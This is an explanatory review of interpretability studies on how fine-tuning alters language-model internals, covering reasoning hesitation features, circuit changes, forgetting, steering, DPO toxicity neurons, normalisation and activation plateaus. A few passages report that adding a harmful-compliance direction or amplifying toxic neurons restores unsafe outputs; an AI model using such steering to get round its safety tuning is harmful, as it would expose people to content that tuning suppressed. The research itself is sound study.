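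Each row of $W_{enc}^\ell$ is a set of readout weights that supplements those of the base MLP, and the matching column of $W_{dec}^\ell$ is the vector the adapter writes in response. Hu and colleagues call each such pair a feature. They gave each of the 28 layers 8,192 features and trained them on 50,000 reasoning transcripts with all other weights frozen.

The difference between the MLPs was much simpler than the MLPs themselves. A transcoder for a whole MLP typically needs 20 to 200 active features per token. The sparsest adapter used 0.1 per layer on average and still cut the disagreement with the reasoning model from 28.5% to 13.6%. The densest used 10 and reached 9.2%, close to the 8.5% that Hu and colleagues got by fine-tuning the hybrid's MLPs directly. The adapters also restored the long responses and typically recovered 50 to 90% of the reasoning model's gains in accuracy.

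### What produces the word "Wait"

Hu and colleagues then used the adapter to find out why the model hesitates. In one example, the model had correctly solved a competition problem and stated the answer (70), but its most likely next word was "Wait". They built an attribution graph, which estimates how much each input token and adapter feature contributes to a prediction. The largest contributions came from features that directly promote hesitation words. These features received input from "template features", which are active only on formatting tokens in the prompt, such as the marker that opens the user's turn. They found no meaningful contribution from the answer 70 and no features that checked the work, so the hesitation doesn't seem to have come from doubt about the result.

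To test this, Hu and colleagues collected every feature of these two kinds. They found 4,812 features with "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" among the ten words they promote most, and 811 template features. Together these make up 2.4% of the adapter. In one test they removed these features from the full adapter, and in another they added only these features to the hybrid.

| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
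|---|---|
| Hybrid with the full adapter | 5.5 |
| the same, without the hesitation features | 1.5 |
| the same, without either group | 0.5 |
| Hybrid alone | near 0 |
| Hybrid with only the template features | 0.2 |
| Hybrid with only the hesitation features | 1.5 |
| Hybrid with both groups | 8.2 |

As Hu and colleagues admit, the removal results are not very surprising, because they had picked most of the features for promoting these words. The addition results are more informative. Adding the two groups together had a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, and adding or removing even 50,000 random features had a smaller effect. Adding just 2.4% of the adapter was enough to make the hybrid hesitate, which largely answers the objection that it is too broken to do so.

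Removing both groups more than halved response length. Accuracy stayed the same on three benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, which consists of hard competition problems. Suppressing the same features in the actual reasoning model also shortened its responses and reduced accuracy slightly more. For this test, Hu and colleagues subtracted only half of each feature's contribution, because subtracting all of it made the output incoherent.

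Except for the template features, the hesitation features received their input mostly from the token embeddings through the frozen base MLPs, and very little from other adapter features. Hu and colleagues conclude that these features rely primarily on representations the base model already had. They would then be new readouts of existing directions, which fits an earlier finding by Ward and colleagues that a backtracking direction already exists in a base model.

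The conclusion needs two qualifications. First, the graph runs through the reasoning model's attention heads, so its "base model" contributions include anything that fine-tuned attention moves between positions. Second, Hu and colleagues projected each model's activations onto the features' encoder directions and checked which inputs gave the largest values. The reasoning model's activations were much better than the base model's at identifying the inputs on which the features were active. If the features depended only on what the base model already represented, both sets of activations should have done about equally well. The test covered all the adapter's features, not the hesitation features specifically, but it suggests that fine-tuning changed both the stream and how MLPs read it.

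### The bridging loss

The way Hu and colleagues trained their adapters provides some of the most direct evidence that a close match doesn't guarantee the same use. They compared the replacement model (the hybrid with its adapter) with the reasoning model on its final predictions and on its hidden states. A hidden state is the residual stream after a given layer. With $h_\ell$ for the reasoning model's hidden state and $\hat h_\ell$ for the replacement's, the error is

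$$\sum_\ell \frac{\|\hat h_\ell - h_\ell\|^2}{\|h_\ell\|^2}$$

They also added a bridging loss, which takes the hidden state of one model, runs it through the remaining layers of the other, and measures how far the resulting prediction is from the reasoning model's own. In one direction, the loss at layer $\ell$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(y_{target},\ (M^L\circ\cdots\circ M^{\ell+1})(\hat h_\ell)\big)$$

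where $M^{\ell+1}$ to $M^L$ are the reasoning model's later layers and $y_{target}$ is its normal prediction. The other direction feeds $h_\ell$ into the later layers of the replacement model. This is similar to the splice test for SAEs, except that it exchanges states both ways and serves as a training objective.

Hu and colleagues then trained an adapter without the bridging loss. Its hidden-state error stayed very low, but its predictions diverged considerably more when the researchers swapped groups of layers between the two models. The effect was greatest when the last layers came from the replacement model. They plot these results as curves and don't give numbers for the size of the increase.

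In that last swap, the late layers of the replacement model received hidden states from the reasoning model. These were very close to the states the layers had received in training, but the resulting predictions were noticeably different. The late layers had probably come to depend on small peculiarities of the replacement's early layers, which the reasoning model's states lack. Training still included a penalty on the final prediction, so early and late errors could cancel as long as the early and late layers were used together. The Jacobian argument allows for this, because an error that is small overall can lie in a direction to which the later layers are very sensitive.

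With the bridging loss, swapping any of the tested groups of layers changed the predictions less than replacing all the layers did. The later layers of either model could then use the other's hidden states reasonably well. So training can match how two models use their activations as well as the activations themselves, but matching the activations alone doesn't ensure that the models use them the same way.

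This result comes from real 7-billion-parameter networks, so it is more convincing than a two-dimensional example. But the mismatch arose because researchers trained an artificial component without a particular penalty, and ordinary fine-tuning might rarely produce one. The error measure can also make the match look closer than it is, much as outliers inflate explained variance.

*Represented but misread* (2026) used similar exchanges between models before and after post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. It concludes that post-training changed how the models read out information they still represented. The exchanges pointed to the early layers for information about authorship and to the middle layers for negated statements, although many researchers expect fine-tuning to alter mainly the last layers. The paper bases its conclusion on these exchanges because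 a probe (a classifier trained on activations) can find information that the model never uses. It also cautions that its steering results show which way the model's answer moves when someone adds a direction, but that the model may not normally rely on that direction.

### Counting changed nodes and edges

If fine-tuning mostly changes how components read one another, the same heads and MLPs should stay involved in a task while the connections between them change. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, report this pattern in circuits, the parts of a model that carry out particular tasks. A circuit's nodes are components such as heads and MLPs, and an edge connects a node to a later one that reads its output.

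Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of arithmetic problem that it initially did badly. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, for example, full fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 18.3% to 79.2%. At each of several checkpoints, they ran the model on pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as a plus sign in place of a minus sign, and gave each edge the score

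$$\left|(e_{corr} - e_{clean})^\top\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{e_k}L\right|$$

$e_{clean}$ and $e_{corr}$ are the activations for the original and the altered prompt, and the gradient measures how strongly the loss $L$ responds to changes in the activation at $m=5$ points between the two. They kept the top 5% of edges as the circuit. To get a change rate for nodes, they counted how many entered or left the circuit between each checkpoint and the next, averaged these counts, and divided by the number of nodes in the initial circuit. They calculated the rate for edges the same way, and it was two to three times the rate for nodes.

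The counting method probably exaggerates how much edges change relative to nodes. It selects edges, so a node presumably stays in the circuit as long as it keeps at least one. If fine-tuning replaced a random tenth of all edges, a node with ten edges would have only a one in ten billion chance of losing them all. The edge count would then change a lot and the node count hardly at all, whatever had happened inside the nodes. The fixed 5% cutoff makes this worse, because a tiny change in score can push one edge out of the circuit and bring another in. An edge that keeps crossing the cutoff is also counted again at every checkpoint.

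A fairer comparison would measure how much nodes and edges change across repeated extractions of the circuit from the same model. Wang and colleagues altered part of the data to check how stable the edges were, and found the circuits of the pretrained and fine-tuned models much more stable than those of a randomly initialised one. But they didn't use this check to correct the change rates. They found the same ordering with full fine-tuning, three less resource-intensive fine-tuning methods and two larger models. The pattern therefore isn't peculiar to one setup, but every comparison used the same way of counting.

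An edge's score can also change while the readout weights stay the same. The first factor in the formula depends on what the earlier component writes, and only the second depends on how later components respond, so a new edge may appear because the earlier component writes a stronger signal.

Wang and colleagues gave extra trainable weights to the five layers where edges had changed most. This raised accuracy on the problems with numbers up to 300 to 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose five layers at random. Edge changes therefore help locate the layers that matter for fine-tuning, but node changes might have picked out the same layers, so this result doesn't show which of the two matters more. Wang and colleagues also note that earlier studies used tasks the base model already did well, and found that fine-tuning mostly kept existing circuits and added some components. A direction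 is probably more likely to keep its role in such cases.

### Fast suppression and slow drift

A model can stop producing something long before it stops representing it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, studied this with an artificial grammar with a known hidden structure. Each sequence starts as one symbol, and every symbol expands into two at each of four levels, which gives 16 tokens. Every symbol has several interchangeable expansions, much like synonyms. They trained small transformers on the full grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of the expansions. They added no penalty for the expansions they left out.

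In the main experiment, three of each symbol's six expansions remained. The share of deleted expansions in the sequences that the model generated soon fell from one half to nearly zero. But if a deleted expansion appeared in the context, the model continued to treat it like its synonyms. Luo and colleagues measured this by replacing one kept expansion in an input $x$ with a deleted synonym, which gives $Rx$, and comparing the final activations:

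$$q^R = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat h(x)\cdot\hat h(Rx)\big]$$

Here $\hat h$ is the activation after rescaling each of its $d$ coordinates to a standard mean and spread. The score stayed close to 1 until fine-tuning had run for orders of magnitude more steps than the suppression took. During that time, the model still predicted the right continuations after contexts containing deleted expansions.

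To explain the fast suppression, Luo and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which fine-tuning can change nothing except the readout. A fixed encoder turns each context into a vector $\phi_h$, which depends only on the hidden symbol $h$ behind it, and a trainable matrix $W$ turns this vector into next-token scores $W\phi_h$. The vectors for different symbols are perpendicular and have squared length $d\kappa$. The first step of fine-tuning then changes the scores by

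$$\eta\,d\,\kappa\,\pi_h\,(q_h - p_h)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\pi_h$ is how often the symbol occurs in the fine-tuning data, $p_h$ holds the pretrained model's next-token probabilities and $q_h$ those in the fine-tuning data. Scores fall for tokens that have become rarer and rise for those that have become more common. The vectors $\phi_h$ don't move at all, so a direction for the symbol fits exactly as well as before. But adding that direction now favours different tokens.

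The size of $q_h - p_h$ also predicts roughly how long suppression should take at each level of the grammar. With three expansions left, suppression at each level should take about 1.7 times as long as at the level below, and the transformers followed this pattern.

Still, the real networks changed more than their readout. Luo and colleagues compared them with a linear approximation around the pretrained weights. This approximation can't develop new features as it trains. It began to suppress the lowest-level rules at the same time as the full network, but took longer at the higher levels. They conclude that changes in the features also matter at those levels. The network also uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so changing its final readout changes the input to its first layer.

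$q^R$ compares two inputs within the same fine-tuned model, so it does not measure whether a direction from the base model transfers. It would remain at 1 even if every activation had rotated away from the base model's. The supplementary linear probes have the same limitation because Luo and colleagues fitted new ones at each checkpoint. The weights had moved only a little by the time suppression was complete, which makes a large rotation unlikely, but no one tested whether the base model's directions still fitted or what steering with them would do.

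The slow loss of the representations appears to have a different cause from the suppression. With the optimiser Luo and colleagues used, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$. After $t$ steps, a weight has moved about $\eta t$ if the steps consistently point the same way, and about $\eta\sqrt t$ if they are random. The time needed to move a given distance should therefore be proportional to $1/\eta$ for consistent steps and $1/\eta^2$ for random ones. When the team varied the learning rate tenfold, the time to suppression scaled as $1/\eta$ and the time to lose the representations scaled as $1/\eta^2$. The representations also decayed on the same schedule when the team changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely. A strong enough pull towards the pretrained weights preserved the representations for the whole run without delaying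 the suppression.

They found a similar sequence in ordinary language. They trained a model with 34 million parameters on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before step 100. It began to lose the difference between its representations of normal and shuffled French sentences only after that. French came back immediately if they resumed bilingual training before this loss, and much more slowly if they resumed it afterwards. English and Turkish gave similar results. In two Qwen coding models fine-tuned to prefer one formatting style, the two changes happened at separate times only in some cases.

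One hundred steps in the English–French experiment is only about 3.3 million tokens, so the period in which a model has the old representation but not the old behaviour can be short. Its length in a large model is hard to predict from these experiments because it depends on the learning rate and any regularisation.

### Where an injected vector ends up

A change in readout can also appear in how later layers transform an added vector. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned models to report when someone had added a steering vector to their activations. In Gemma 2 9B, they added vectors for concepts such as "anger" at layer 28 of 42 and recorded the resulting change in the residual stream at layer 41. The changes for different concepts gradually turned towards a shared "detection direction". Their average cosine similarity with this direction rose from about 0.2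 at layer 28 to about 0.75 at the end.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa summarised the layers in between with an affine map (a linear map plus a constant offset), which predicts the change at layer 41 from the concept vector $v_c$:

$$\hat\Delta_c = A v_c + b$$

The researchers fitted the predictor on 140 concepts and tested it on 28 others. For those 28, its predictions had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the actual changes, compared with 0.44 for simply rescaling the original vector. Adding the predicted change directly at layer 41 gave nearly the same probability of a detection report as normal steering (0.503 against 0.502). Adding the raw concept vector there gave 0.326, slightly below the 0.348 without steering.

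Fonseca Rivera and Africa then switched off the fine-tuned weights and fitted the same kind of map to the original model. In this comparison, the held-out cosine was 0.79 for the original model and 0.83 for the fine-tuned one, so a linear map described both about equally well. But the two maps sent the vectors in different directions. Adding the original model's predicted change to the fine-tuned model didn't trigger a detection report. They conclude that fine-tuning redirected a linear pathway that already existed.

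The experiment clearly shows that two versions of a model can carry an injected vector to different places even when a linear map fits both almost equally well. The evidence for a pre-existing pathway is weaker. Many networks might pass a vector through a dozen layers in a roughly linear way, so a good linear fit in the original model isn't strong evidence of a specific mechanism that fine-tuning reused. The failed injection was also an easy result to get, since random noise of the same length didn't trigger a report either. Fonseca Rivera and Africa don't give the angle between the two predictions, so the size of the redirection is unknown.

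Another direction kept much of its old role after the same fine-tuning. Fonseca Rivera and Africa took a direction for compliance with harmful requests from the original Qwen 2.5 32B and added it to both the original and the fine-tuned version. At the highest strength, compliance rose from 1% to 19% in the original and from 23% to 55% in the fine-tuned model. Whether the direction's effect grew or shrank depends on the scale. It was larger in the fine-tuned model in percentage points (32 against 18) but less than half as large in log-odds (1.4 against 3.1), which allow for how hard it is to move a rate that starts near zero. The log-odds comparison is uncertain, though, because the original model's starting rate comes from a single response out of 100.

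## Thresholds and other nonlinear responses

A direction's effect can disappear even when every readout weight stays the same. An MLP neuron applies a nonlinear function to its input before it writes anything to the stream. The simplest such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron with input weights $k$ and a constant offset $b$ then outputs

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(k\cdot x+b)=\max(0,\;k\cdot x+b)$$

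Suppose a direction $d$ satisfies $k\cdot d=1$ in both the source and the target model, so adding $\alpha d$ raises the neuron's input by $\alpha$ in each. The rest of the activation contributes −1 to that input in the source and −3 in the target.

| Amount of $d$ added | Source output | Target output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |

A researcher who steers only at strength 2 would conclude that the direction does nothing in the target. At strength 4, the same researcher would find a third of the effect seen in the original model. Both neurons gain one unit of output per unit of $d$ once they are active, but the target neuron needs two more units of $d$ to become active. The Jacobian at the starting point doesn't show this difference, because both neurons start out inactive and have a slope of zero.

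Ablation can mislead in the same way. If a text adds 3 units of $d$ to the stream, the source neuron outputs 2 and the target neuron outputs 0. Removing $d$ reduces the source neuron's output to 0, while the target neuron's output stays at 0.

A very small difference between the activations can produce the gap of two units. Suppose $d$ has length 1 and $k$ has length 2. The part of $k$ perpendicular to $d$ then has length $\sqrt3$, so moving the activation by 1.15 in the direction opposite to that part lowers the neuron's input by 2 without changing the amount of $d$ in the stream. If the activation has length 100 and the move is perpendicular to the activation, the old and new activations have a cosine similarity of 0.9999. Lowering $b$ by 2 would have the same effect on the neuron's input without changing the activations.

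A model has many thousands of neurons with different thresholds, so its output usually responds to steering more gradually than one neuron does.

### Smooth gates and attention

Most language models use smoother functions than ReLU. GPT-2 uses GeLU, while Llama and Mistral use SiLU, which is $z/(1+e^{-z})$. Both are close to ReLU for large inputs but give small negative outputs for moderately negative ones. With SiLU in the example above, adding $2d$ raises the source neuron's output by 1.00 but lowers the target neuron's by only 0.13.

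Llama, Gemma and Mistral also use gated units, in which two sets of input weights work together:

$$\big(\sigma(W_1x)\odot W_2x\big)\,W_V$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry, and $W_V$ holds the output weights. If only $W_2$ reads a direction, the direction's effect on a neuron is proportional to the gate $\sigma(W_1x)$, which depends on the rest of the activation. With SiLU, a gate input of 2 gives a factor of 1.76 and a gate input of −2 gives −0.24. Adding the same amount of the direction would therefore have about a seventh of the effect at −2 as at 2, with the opposite sign, even though $W_1$, $W_2$ and the direction are the same.

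Attention heads are also nonlinear. A head gives every earlier position a score and converts the scores to weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Suppose adding a direction at one position raises that position's score by 2. If the position had 30% of the head's attention, its share rises to 76%. If other positions had much higher scores and this one had only 1%, its share rises to 7%. So a fine-tune can weaken a direction's effect on a head by making the head attend strongly to other positions.

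### Preference tuning and toxic neurons

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, described a real case that looks a lot like the threshold example. They studied GPT-2 Medium before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of fine-tuning that uses pairs of continuations of the same prompt $w$. One continuation, $y_+$, is preferred to the other, $y_-$, and training minimises

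$$-\log s\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid w)}{\pi_{ref}(y_+\mid w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid w)}{\pi_{ref}(y_-\mid w)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to a continuation, $\pi_{ref}$ is the probability given by a frozen copy of the original model, $\beta$ is a constant, and $s$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the model favours the preferred continuation more than the frozen copy does. Lee and colleagues made 24,576 pairs from Wikipedia sentences, each with a harmless continuation and a toxic one. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs.

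To find where the original model produced toxic text, they trained a probe on the last layer's activations for over 560,000 online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. The probe was 94% accurate on held-out comments. They then looked for MLP neurons whose output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. These neurons promote insults and swear words, and their output vectors have a causal role in the original model. The model's average toxicity score was 0.453 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. Subtracting one neuron's output vector from the last layer's activations lowered the score to 0.305, and subtracting the probe direction lowered it to 0.245. DPO lowered it to 0.208.

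After DPO, every weight vector in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, including the input and output weights of the toxic neurons, but these neurons were less active. Lee and colleagues compared the two models' residual streams just before the relevant MLPs and found a consistent shift that moved many activations out of the region where a toxic neuron responds. In the earlier example, this corresponds to the neuron's weights staying nearly the same while its starting input falls from −1 towards −3.

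Most of the earlier neurons' output weights moved in the direction opposite to the shift, but these changes still produced it because of GeLU. Most neurons are inactive on a given token, and GeLU gives them a small negative output. Multiplying the weight changes by this negative output reverses their direction. Each weight moves only slightly, but the contributions of many neurons add up.

Lee and colleagues then multiplied the input weights of seven toxic neurons by ten in the tuned model. Toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, about its original level, while the model predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. The scaling makes the neurons respond more strongly in the regions that trigger them. It doesn't enlarge those regions under the paper's own definition, although the paper describes it that way. The definition has no offset, so $10\,k\cdot x$ is negative whenever $k\cdot x$ is negative,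 and the boundary stays where it was. The experiment shows that the tuned model can still produce toxic text if these neurons are amplified enough, but not that their lower activity caused the earlier drop in toxicity.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested that claim directly. In the untuned version of each of four models, they took the 256 neurons whose output weights best matched a toxicity probe and set their activations to the average values the same neurons had after DPO. If quieter toxic neurons explained the improvement, this patch should have made the untuned model about as harmless as the tuned one.

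| Model | Untuned | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched | After DPO | Share of DPO's effect from the 256 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 | 2.5% |

The toxicity scores come from a different classifier, so GPT-2's don't match the earlier ones. The toxic neurons account for about a quarter of the effect in the model that Lee and colleagues studied and for almost none of it in Llama and Gemma. Counting only the neurons that visibly promote toxic words gave even smaller shares, from 0.4% to 19.7%.

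The rest of the effect was spread over the whole network. A neuron with activation $m$ and output weights $v$ contributes $m\,(v\cdot\hat W)$ to toxicity, where $\hat W$ is the probe direction scaled to length 1. The table divides the neurons whose contribution fell into four groups, by whether they write towards or away from toxicity and whether their activation before tuning was positive or negative. The original explanation covered only neurons with positive activations that write towards toxicity. In GPT-2 Medium, these made up 6.9% of the neurons whose contribution fell.

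The smoothness of the activation function matters here because many neurons had negative activations, on average about half of those in the three larger models and 87% of those in GPT-2 Medium. With ReLU, these neurons would have written nothing to the residual stream and small shifts in their inputs would have had no effect, but with GeLU or SiLU each can contribute a little. Yang and colleagues also changed the activations of 55% of the neurons in the untuned Llama model by 1%, and its toxicity score fell to 0.241, the same as after DPO. After this edit, the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped less with the real text than they did after DPO.

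Patching the four groups together reduced toxicity more than DPO in two models and nearly as much in the other two, but this comparison makes the explanation look stronger than it is. The groups contain only neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell during DPO, a little over half of the total. The patch leaves out the neurons whose contribution rose, so it isn't surprising that it sometimes reduced toxicity more than DPO did. It also holds each patched neuron at a constant average, which removes the neuron's normal variation from one token to the next.

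Both studies compare a model with its own fine-tune, which makes them more relevant to transferred directions than most work on nonlinear responses. Their results suggest that the threshold mechanism occurs in real models but is a minor cause of this change in behaviour. Neither study steered the tuned model with the untuned model's toxicity direction over a range of strengths, which would have shown whether DPO raised the strength needed to produce toxic text.

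### The size of the whole activation

Before each attention block and each MLP, and again before the output matrix, a transformer rescales the residual stream. The classic version is layer normalisation, or LayerNorm:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}(x_h-\mu)^2+\epsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the activation's $H$ entries, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which leaves out the mean. Subtracting the mean and applying $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are linear steps that can be merged into neighbouring weights. Dividing by $\sigma$ is not linear, because $\sigma$ depends on the whole activation.

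A fixed addition has a smaller effect on a longer activation. If we add a vector of length 50 at right angles to an activation of length 500, the activation turns by 5.7 degrees. If the activation has length 3,600, it turns by only 0.8 degrees. Nearly all of the addition's effect on later components comes from this turn. These activation lengths are realistic. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first token's activation in GPT-2 Medium grows from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer and is usually close to ten times as long as those at other positions.

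Cosine similarity ignores length, so it can't detect when activations get longer or shorter. If fine-tuning doubled the length of every activation at some layer without changing its direction, each activation would have a cosine of 1 with its old version, but steering with the same vector at the same strength would have roughly half the effect. Setting the strength as a fraction of the activation's length corrects for the change in length.

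Many interpretability methods ignore changes in the divisor $\sigma$. Direct logit attribution, for example, holds $\sigma$ fixed and multiplies an attention head's output by the output matrix to estimate how much the head contributes to a token's score. Baroni and colleagues compared these estimates with the real direct effects in GPT-2 Small, which they measured by subtracting the head's output from the final activation and recalculating $\sigma$. Over 1,000 sequences, the average error was 49% of the average size of the real effect.

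They also removed the division altogether by replacing $\sigma$ with its average value in one normalisation layer at a time, fine-tuning the model between removals so that it could recover. The fine-tuning took 300 to 800 steps, depending on the model's size. On a filtered sample of ordinary text, the resulting versions of GPT-2 had a loss only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model. The attribution error fell to zero because nothing nonlinear remained between a head's output and the token scores.

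Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the effect of swapping an activation. Removing normalisation didn't make these estimates more accurate, so their errors must come mainly from other nonlinearities, such as those in attention and the MLPs. First-order estimates with a Jacobian have the same weakness, and removing normalisation probably wouldn't make them more accurate either.

### Neurons that work only through normalisation

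Removing LayerNorm changed what some neurons do, even though their weights still looked the same. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in the last MLP whose outputs lie mostly along directions that the output matrix maps to nearly zero. These neurons act through the final normalisation to raise or lower the model's confidence without changing which token is most likely.

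Suppose the part of the activation that determines the token scores has length 100, and a neuron adds a component of length 75 at right angles to it. The total length rises to 125, so after normalisation the first part is 80% as large as it would be without the neuron. A score gap of 5 between the two leading tokens shrinks to 4, and the odds between them fall from about 148:1 to about 55:1. If the model divided by a constant instead of the total length, the neuron's output would have no effect on the odds.

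Baroni and colleagues looked for these neurons in three versions of GPT-2 Medium: the original, one fine-tuned without LayerNorm, and a control that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm. They searched using only the weights, looking for neurons that have large weights and affect all token scores about equally. The same three neurons ranked highest in every version. They then replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss. The loss rose for all three neurons in the original model, but this effect disappeared completely in the model without LayerNorm.

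That model was also more confident than the original. The average entropy of its predictions, a measure of how widely they spread over tokens, fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the three neurons account for only part of this, because the other components also have to process activations that vary more in length.

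Developers don't normally remove LayerNorm, so this result demonstrates the mechanism more than it shows what fine-tuning usually does. The control is closer to ordinary practice, and ablating the neurons there already had a much weaker effect than in the original. Baroni and colleagues attribute this to their fine-tuning settings. Whatever the cause, 500 steps of ordinary fine-tuning greatly reduced the causal role of neurons that still ranked first by the usual weight-based criteria.

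### Activation plateaus

The effects described so far happen in single components. When an activation passes through dozens of layers, their combined response can be flat across a region, called an activation plateau, and then change abruptly at its edge. A steering vector too short to move the activation off the plateau has almost no effect, however well it matches the target model's activations.

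Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, measured how plateaus develop during training. They took the activations $A$ and $B$ of two prompts after the first layer, replaced $A$ with a mixture of the two, and measured how far the last layer's activation $F$ moved:

$$d(\alpha)=\|F(A)-F(A+\alpha(B-A))\|$$

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". As $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1, the output of a small Qwen2 model stayed nearly constant except for a jump somewhere in the middle. When the two prompts had similar meanings, the output changed at a steady rate, which suggests that both activations lay in the same region.

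Janiak and colleagues then used 1,000 pairs of unrelated 10-token prompts from English books and repeated the measurement on checkpoints of OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B from throughout training. In the untrained models, $d(\alpha)$ was almost a straight line. The jump became steeper during training, and the increase levelled off earlier in the smaller model. Among fully trained models, larger ones had steeper jumps. Two-dimensional slices through the activation space of OLMo-7B showed a smooth gradient at first and distinct regions with sharp borders later. Some of these regions appeared to split during training.

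A step 20% of the way from $A$ to $B$ would therefore produce roughly 20% of the full change in an untrained model and almost none in a well-trained one. This comparison between checkpoints shows that the shape of the response changes as the same model learns. But Janiak and colleagues recomputed $A$ and $B$ at each checkpoint and never moved a direction from one checkpoint to another. The changes also took place over all of pre-training, which is far longer than a typical fine-tune. Similar curves appeared in several other model families, though not in Gemma.

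The plateaus are much larger than the regions in which no gate changes sign. In the same small Qwen2 model, moving between two prompts switched hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer alone, while the output made only one big jump. So one ReLU threshold can't explain a plateau, and we can't predict when the output is about to change by counting how many neurons switch on or off.

### Are plateaus less protective along real features?

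A network that stores more features than it has dimensions can't make all their directions perpendicular, so each active feature adds a little noise to the others. In theory, the network should suppress this noise but still respond to the features themselves. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, June 2026) tested this on six models of up to 9 billion parameters, including Gemma 2 9B, where it found plateaus.

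They turned an activation at layer 2 towards a chosen direction while keeping its length fixed, and measured how far the activation near the end of the model moved. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest turn for which the median movement over 30 prompts exceeds a threshold. They measured it for two directions separately and then for mixtures of the two, where $\varphi$ sets the proportions. They then fitted an exponent $p$, which relates the sine $s$ of the angle for a mixture to the sines $s_1$ and $s_2$ of the angles for the two pure directions:

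$$\frac{1}{s^p}=\frac{\cos^p\varphi}{s_1^p}+\frac{\sin^p\varphi}{s_2^p}$$

After adjusting for how sensitive the model is to each direction, a mixture breaks the plateau with the same size of turn as the pure directions if $p=2$. If $p>2$, the mixture needs a larger turn than they do.

| Type of direction (Gemma 2 9B) | Mean $p$ | Median $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means for a concept or language | 2.42 | 2.30 |
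| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| Directions optimised to have a large effect | 2.21 | 2.16 |
| Differences between random activations | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.97 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.02 |

The best control is the difference between random activations, because it has the same statistical structure as a difference of means but does not represent a concept. Its exponent $p$ was close to 2. Gradually rotating the concept directions towards random ones lowered $p$ steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. The result for concept directions also held in the other five models and with different layers, thresholds and measures of the response.

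The preference is small, though. For two directions with equal plateau-breaking angles, the formula implies that an even mixture needs a turn whose sine is $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as large, which is about 5% larger for $p=2.3$. The preference might be stronger for true features. In a small artificial network with known features, $p$ was 3 to 3.4 along the exact feature directions, which makes the sine 12 to 15% larger, but only 2.3 to 2.6 along directions that had a cosine of about 0.8 with them. A transferred direction that is slightly off could therefore lose some of this preference without looking like a poor match.

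Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus might be unrelated to error correction and could instead reflect general robustness, or a tendency of the layers to pull unusual activations back towards typical ones. They also searched for features by maximising $p$, and their preliminary results suggest that a high $p$ isn't enough to identify a feature.

Sensitivity also varies widely between directions in the same model, which is a more practical finding for transfer. The most responsive directions changed next-token probabilities up to 70 times as much as the least responsive ones, so a single steering strength can be far too weak for one direction and disruptive for another. Each of the six models was a separate replication, so the study doesn't show how much fine-tuning changes a direction's plateau-breaking angle.

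### Basins that steering crosses

If activations lie on separate plateaus, successful steering may consist of moving an activation from one plateau to another. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) investigated this idea in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* by rotating activations through a range of angles at fixed length and measuring how fast the output changed at each angle. Where the output changes slowly, the layers squeeze nearby activations together. They call these regions basins.

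Along the path between two activations from real text, the output usually changed quickly over a stretch that separated two basins. Pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones mostly shared one basin. The height of the barrier between two activations alone distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with a score of 0.94 to 0.996 across models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Artificial activations also became more like real ones as they passed through further layers, which is consistent with the layers correcting errors.

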